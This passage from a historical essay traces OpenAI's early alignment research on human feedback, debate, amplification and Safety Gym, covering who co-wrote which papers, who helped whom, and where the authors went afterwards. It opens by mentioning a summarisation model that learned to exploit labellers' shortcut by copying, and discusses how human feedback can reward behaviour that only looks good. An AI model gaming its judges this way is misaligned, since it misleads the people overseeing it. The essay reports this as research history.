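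Christiano also addressed the worry that human feedback hides problems, since it teaches a model to avoid behaviour that looks bad but not behaviour that only looks good. He replied that researchers can still train models without human feedback, and that using it makes realistic examples of misled judges easier to produce and study. The copying summariser supports him to some extent, because the team learned about the labellers' shortcut by training a model that exploited it.

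If others would have developed the technique anyway, as Christiano claimed, his work did less good as well as less harm. He maintained that starting early was still worthwhile because it let people move on to the next step. But he had expected debate and decomposition to start giving interesting results with models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and he estimated that he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on other things while they waited for somebody else to develop human feedback. Christiano considered this the best argument against the value of the work. He thought there was a stronger case that people worried about safety had done harm by helping to train large language models at all.

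## Shared authors, working relations and later careers

In 2023, while defending the experiments with human feedback against critics, Christiano described them as steps towards amplification and debate. Unlike that later account, by-lines and acknowledgments date from the time of the work. They show who worked with whom, but little about anyone's motives.

### Who wrote what

The table covers the papers that followed *Concrete Problems*, which came before the two strands separated. It omits the three DeepMind researchers who co-wrote the human-preferences paper and the four people who co-wrote the fine-tuning paper but none of the others.

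| Author | Empirical papers | Theoretical papers |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Human preferences, fine-tuning, Safety Gym | Debate, amplification |
| Christiano | Human preferences, fine-tuning | Debate, amplification, human debates (2020) |
| Irving | Fine-tuning | Debate, social scientists |
| Brown | Human preferences, fine-tuning | |
| Ray | Safety Gym | |
| Achiam | Safety Gym | |
| Askell | | Social scientists |
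| Barnes | | Human debates (2020) |
| Shlegeris | | Amplification |

Amodei and Christiano each co-wrote five of the seven papers, and Irving co-wrote three. Irving also worked on the human debates, which Barnes and Christiano wrote up. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who wrote the debate paper together, also trained language models on human judgments.

The overlap in authors is uneven and mostly connects the theoretical papers to the two papers on learning from human judgments. Only Amodei connects Safety Gym, which he wrote with Ray and Achiam, to the other papers in the table. Amodei and Irving would still link everything except Barnes's write-ups if Christiano were left out.

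Amodei's name on both strands' papers may also be weaker evidence of a link between the strands than it seems. He could be listed simply because he was in charge of the people who wrote them. A by-line doesn't distinguish a manager who comments on drafts from a researcher who writes half the code. Amodei comes last on four of his five papers, a position that machine learning papers often give to a senior colleague who supervised the work. A footnote in the Safety Gym paper credits Ray and Achiam with equal contributions and doesn't mention Amodei.

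Achiam's doctoral thesis, from the spring of 2021, suggests that Amodei was more than a nominal co-author. Achiam listed him among his research collaborators and thanked him for the challenge to "favor occam's razor, discard broken ideas, and embrace truth revealed by experiment". Acknowledgments are recollections and tend to be generous, but this one matches the taste for experiment that Amodei had described to Wiblin four years earlier. Before Safety Gym, the two had also written together about a method by which simulated robots learn a range of skills without any reward, work that belongs to neither strand.

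### Who helped whom

In the debate paper's acknowledgments, Irving and colleagues thanked Achiam, Olah and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a researcher at Berkeley, for help with experiment design. Ray and two others informally played versions of the game in which all the debaters were people. Olsson discussed belief bias with the authors. Schulman and another colleague, Harri Edwards, commented on the draft in detail and suggested changes to its structure. Leike and Victoria Krakovna, both at DeepMind, commented on early versions of the idea.

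Both of the researchers who later led Safety Gym had helped with the debate paper about eighteen months before they published their own benchmark. Achiam's help is more interesting because designing an experiment requires understanding what it is meant to test, whereas Ray may have only played the game briefly. It is unclear from the acknowledgments which experiment Achiam worked on, and the paper contains several, most of them only proposals.

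Achiam may also have helped partly because of his connections at Berkeley, where he was a doctoral student. In his thesis, he names Hadfield-Menell and Rohin Shah among his friends and colleagues at the university. Irving and colleagues also thanked Shah for early comments. Some of the apparent contact between two parts of a team at OpenAI may have been among graduate students who already knew one another.

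There is less sign of help in the other direction. The Safety Gym paper has no acknowledgments, but in announcing it OpenAI thanked Christy Dennison, Ethan Knight and Adam Stooke for discussions, research and testing, and Karl Cobbe, Matthias Plappert and Jacob Hilton for feedback on the paper. OpenAI did not thank Irving or Christiano, and the only person it thanked who had written one of the theoretical papers was Askell, for her part in the passage on safety measurement and policy, which has nothing to do with debate.

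An absence like this is weak evidence, since Christiano could have talked to Ray about constraints every week without anyone recording it. Achiam's thesis is more useful because it lists his research collaborators separately from people at OpenAI who taught him something or "inspired me to focus on real problems of consequence". The first list includes Amodei, Ray, Dennison, Knight and Stooke, and the second includes Christiano, Irving, Askell and Leike. He added that naming everyone at OpenAI who belonged on the second list would take up more than half the organisation chart. Achiam therefore valued Christiano and Irving as colleagues but didn't count them as collaborators.

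Ray and colleagues cited the papers on human preferences, amplification and debate. The debate paper cites the human-preferences paper, *Concrete Problems*, the boat race and the amplification paper, which was still in review, but nothing on constrained reinforcement learning, even though Achiam had published Constrained Policy Optimization the year before and was helping with the debate experiments. It mentions safe exploration only in passing, as a problem for other methods, so there was little reason to cite him. Ray and colleagues had more need to discuss alignment, since they were answering the objection that constraints don't solve it.

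### Debate without the arguments

Irving's March 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute is the best contemporary account of how theory and experiment fitted together. In it he recalled how he had come up with debate a year or more earlier, and described the projects the team was then working on. His description of those projects is better evidence than his recollections because he did not yet know how the work would turn out.

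The interviewer asked where debate belonged in OpenAI's research. Irving answered that the broad aim was to make AI safe by learning what people want, and that this had three parts:

- The mechanics of machine learning, such as learning from small samples, asking basic questions and dealing with poor data.
- The human side, meaning how people respond to questions and how best to ask them.
- Scalability, meaning how to keep the system working when the agents are stronger than people. Amplification and debate belonged here.

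The human-preferences paper fits the first part, and the call for social scientists fits the second. On this description, both belong to one project with the theoretical papers, but the description doesn't include safe exploration. Irving may have been speaking only for his own group, since the slides he presented a month later list Robustness as a separate subteam.

He also said that the team's language experiments at the time were "zero step debate, or one step debate", in which a model answered a question and a person judged whether the answer was good. The next stage, he said, would add a counterargument. The same language model could write both, rewarded first for answering well and then, with the reward reversed, for showing that the answer was wrong. Longer debates could follow as models improved.

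Irving wanted to test whether the debaters could rely on ordinary language modelling or would need a search procedure like the one in DeepMind's Go programs. He saw an advantage in the first stage, predicting a person's verdict on a text, because it was a standard task and the safety researchers could adopt whatever methods the rest of the field found for it.

The fine-tuning paper, which came out six months later, fits this description. A model wrote a summary and people judged it, with no opponent to reply. Irving saw this as a debate without the arguments, though his co-authors may not have seen it that way. Christiano later remembered it as preparation for amplification, so both men saw the experiment as a first step and differed mainly over whether it led towards debate or amplification.

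Irving and Christiano, who both worked in the theoretical strand, also had a serious technical disagreement about amplification itself. Although debate had grown out of their talks about amplification, Irving could not offer a strong argument for being optimistic about it. They differed over how people should split questions. To decide where to go on holiday, Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Ought, were inclined to start by asking what would be a good way to decide. Irving thought this soon leads to questions about how to choose a way of deciding, and called the result "kind of a mess". In a debate, the first two moves can simply be to propose Bali and Alaska. Irving wanted people to do the simplest reasoning that a task allows, because he expected this to produce better answers.

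### Oracles and cars

Irving and the Safety Gym researchers also had different kinds of systems in mind. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he didn't want to put an AGI to work immediately on "fast twitch" tasks, such as driving a car. He preferred to use it as an oracle, a system that answers questions, on problems where people can wait a minute while it debates with itself. Debate can in principle control an agent that acts in the world, but the direct way is to hold a new debate about every action. Irving hoped that, for a while after AGI arrived, people would not need systems that take a million actions in a row.

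Safety Gym is about systems that take a million actions in a row. Ray and colleagues had in mind robots and self-driving cars that learn in the real world, where any step could cause harm. An oracle that gives a subtly misleading answer is a different problem, and a debate that takes a minute is a reasonable way to address it.

The two approaches can be combined. Irving suggested that if people trusted an oracle's answers, they could have it generate the data to train a much smaller network that drives the car. That network would still have to learn to drive without hitting anyone, and limits on its behaviour could help. Ray and colleagues had also counted misleading answers among their examples of harm. But nobody on either side worked out how to combine the approaches in the papers of these years.

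They seemed to disagree more directly about what makes an action safe. Irving gave reversibility as an example of a safety problem that could be solved separately, with the proviso that an agent may take irreversible actions if it needs to. Eight months later, Ray and colleagues wrote that defining safety by whether the agent can always return to where it was is flawed, because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. Irving's proviso already allows for this, but his choice of example does suggest that constrained reinforcement learning was not the first thing he thought of when he considered solving safety problems separately.

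Achiam's thesis comes closest to a statement from the safe reinforcement learning side. He complained that AI safety researchers neglect established engineering practice, but he criticized the whole field and named no colleagues. His examples of research heading in the right direction were Mitchell and colleagues (2019) and Raji and colleagues (2020), who wrote about documenting and auditing AI models. He included none of OpenAI's alignment work. He also argued that safety is a property of a whole system, since components that are safe separately can do harm together. Debate's inventors might have agreed with this principle, as they expected debate to need other methods alongside it. But they were looking for an overall framework, and Achiam thought other industries already had one.

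### How later researchers sorted the papers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues sorted earlier alignment research into two groups. The first, which included the papers on debate and amplification, directly tackled the problem of supervising superhuman models but was limited to theory and toy problems. The second, which included the human-preferences paper and OpenAI's work on summarising books, consisted of experiments in which people supervised present-day models. These experiments did not address the difficulties that superhuman models may bring.

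This is close to the division between a theoretical and an empirical strand, and it comes from people who knew the work well. Leike had co-written the human-preferences paper, and Jeff Wu had co-written the fine-tuning paper and led the work on books. They were not neutral, however, since the passage is in the introduction and sets up a new method meant to combine the strengths of both groups.

The method uses a weak model in place of the human supervisor. A small model learns a task from correct answers and then labels new examples, with some mistakes. A much stronger model trains on those labels. Burns and colleagues measured how much of the difference between the two models survives:

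$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one would reach 90% if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% with the weak model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap. GPT-4 recovered roughly half of the gap when it learned language tasks from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% when the researchers also encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions. The results were much worse when the task was to act as a reward model for ChatGPT. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that human feedback alone will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

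"AI safety via debate" had reported a similar experiment with handwritten digits, in which the debaters knew more than the judge. Both experiments use a gap in ability that researchers can create now to stand in for a future one, so it is slightly harsh to call the earlier one a toy problem, even though its judge saw only six pixels.

Burns and colleagues sort papers by their evidence in the introduction, but by their purpose in the review of related research. The review's scalable oversight category includes debate, amplification and an experimental paper on models that write critiques, because all three try to help people supervise models. The introduction had put the critiques paper in the empirical group. The review puts the human-preferences paper under imitation and preference learning, because that paper assumes that human supervision is already good enough.

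Ray and colleagues had grouped the research differently again in 2019. Their review of earlier work puts the papers on human preferences, including the experiments with Atari games, in the same group as those on amplification and debate, because all of them treat an agent as safe if it acts as people prefer. Constrained reinforcement learning, including Ray and colleagues' own work, is in a separate group. The by-lines support this grouping better than the one in Burns and colleagues' introduction.

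### Where they went

When OpenAI announced in late 2020 that Amodei was leaving, it credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting the direction of research alongside Sutskever. It didn't mention any of the safety papers. OpenAI, which had released its first commercial product that year, said his new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Its leaders did not attribute the departures to a division between theoretical and experimental work. The announcement gives only OpenAI's understanding of Amodei's plans, and it does not name the colleagues who were joining him.

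The project became Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Brown and Olah were among its co-founders, and Askell and Olsson joined them. The table shows where the main authors went:

| Person | Papers at OpenAI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Both strands | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Brown | Empirical | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Askell | Theoretical | Anthropic |
| Irving | Both strands | DeepMind, then UK AISI, then Resolution |
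| Christiano | Both strands | Alignment Research Center, then US government |
| Barnes | Theoretical | Alignment Research Center, then METR |
| Achiam | Empirical | Stayed at OpenAI |
| Ray | Empirical | Still at OpenAI in early 2022 |

The departures did not split along theoretical and empirical lines. One author from the theoretical side, one from the empirical side and one who had worked on both joined Anthropic. The three people who had written for both strands went to three different organisations, and Irving left before Amodei did. The two who stayed were Safety Gym's two lead authors, but two people are too few to show a pattern, and the paper's third author, Amodei, led the largest group out.

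The same announcement may hint at why OpenAI still suited Achiam. In it, OpenAI put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships, made safety a key part of her role, and promised to learn about safe deployment by using models in products. Murati had supported the Safety Gym project. In his thesis a few months later, Achiam called for standard ways to analyse hazards and test AI systems in particular uses, the kind of work a company with products needs. OpenAI made him its head of mission alignment in 2024. He has not said that any of this was why he stayed, so the connection is a guess.

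Ray, a lead author of Safety Gym, later published with Christiano and Askell, who had both written about debate. All three co-wrote "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (Ouyang et al., 2022), which described the method behind ChatGPT. Christiano and Askell had left OpenAI by the time it came out. The paper was about learning from human judgments and did not deal with constraints.

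Others moved to different kinds of work. Barnes, who had used debates between people to study how future AI systems might debate, founded METR, which measures what current AI models can do. Christiano turned first to more theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit he founded. He and his colleagues there posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Burns and colleagues summarise as getting a superhuman model to reveal what it knows even under worst-case assumptions. He then joined the US AI Safety Institute, a government body later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where he worked on evaluating the most capable models, including for risks to national security. Irving's work changed least, as he continued to develop the theory of debate at DeepMind. UK AISI now funds research on debate.

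In 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's own board. He kept his government post as a senior technical adviser, but in that role he will recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In describing his earlier years at OpenAI, the Foundation credits him with foundational work on human feedback but does not mention amplification or debate.
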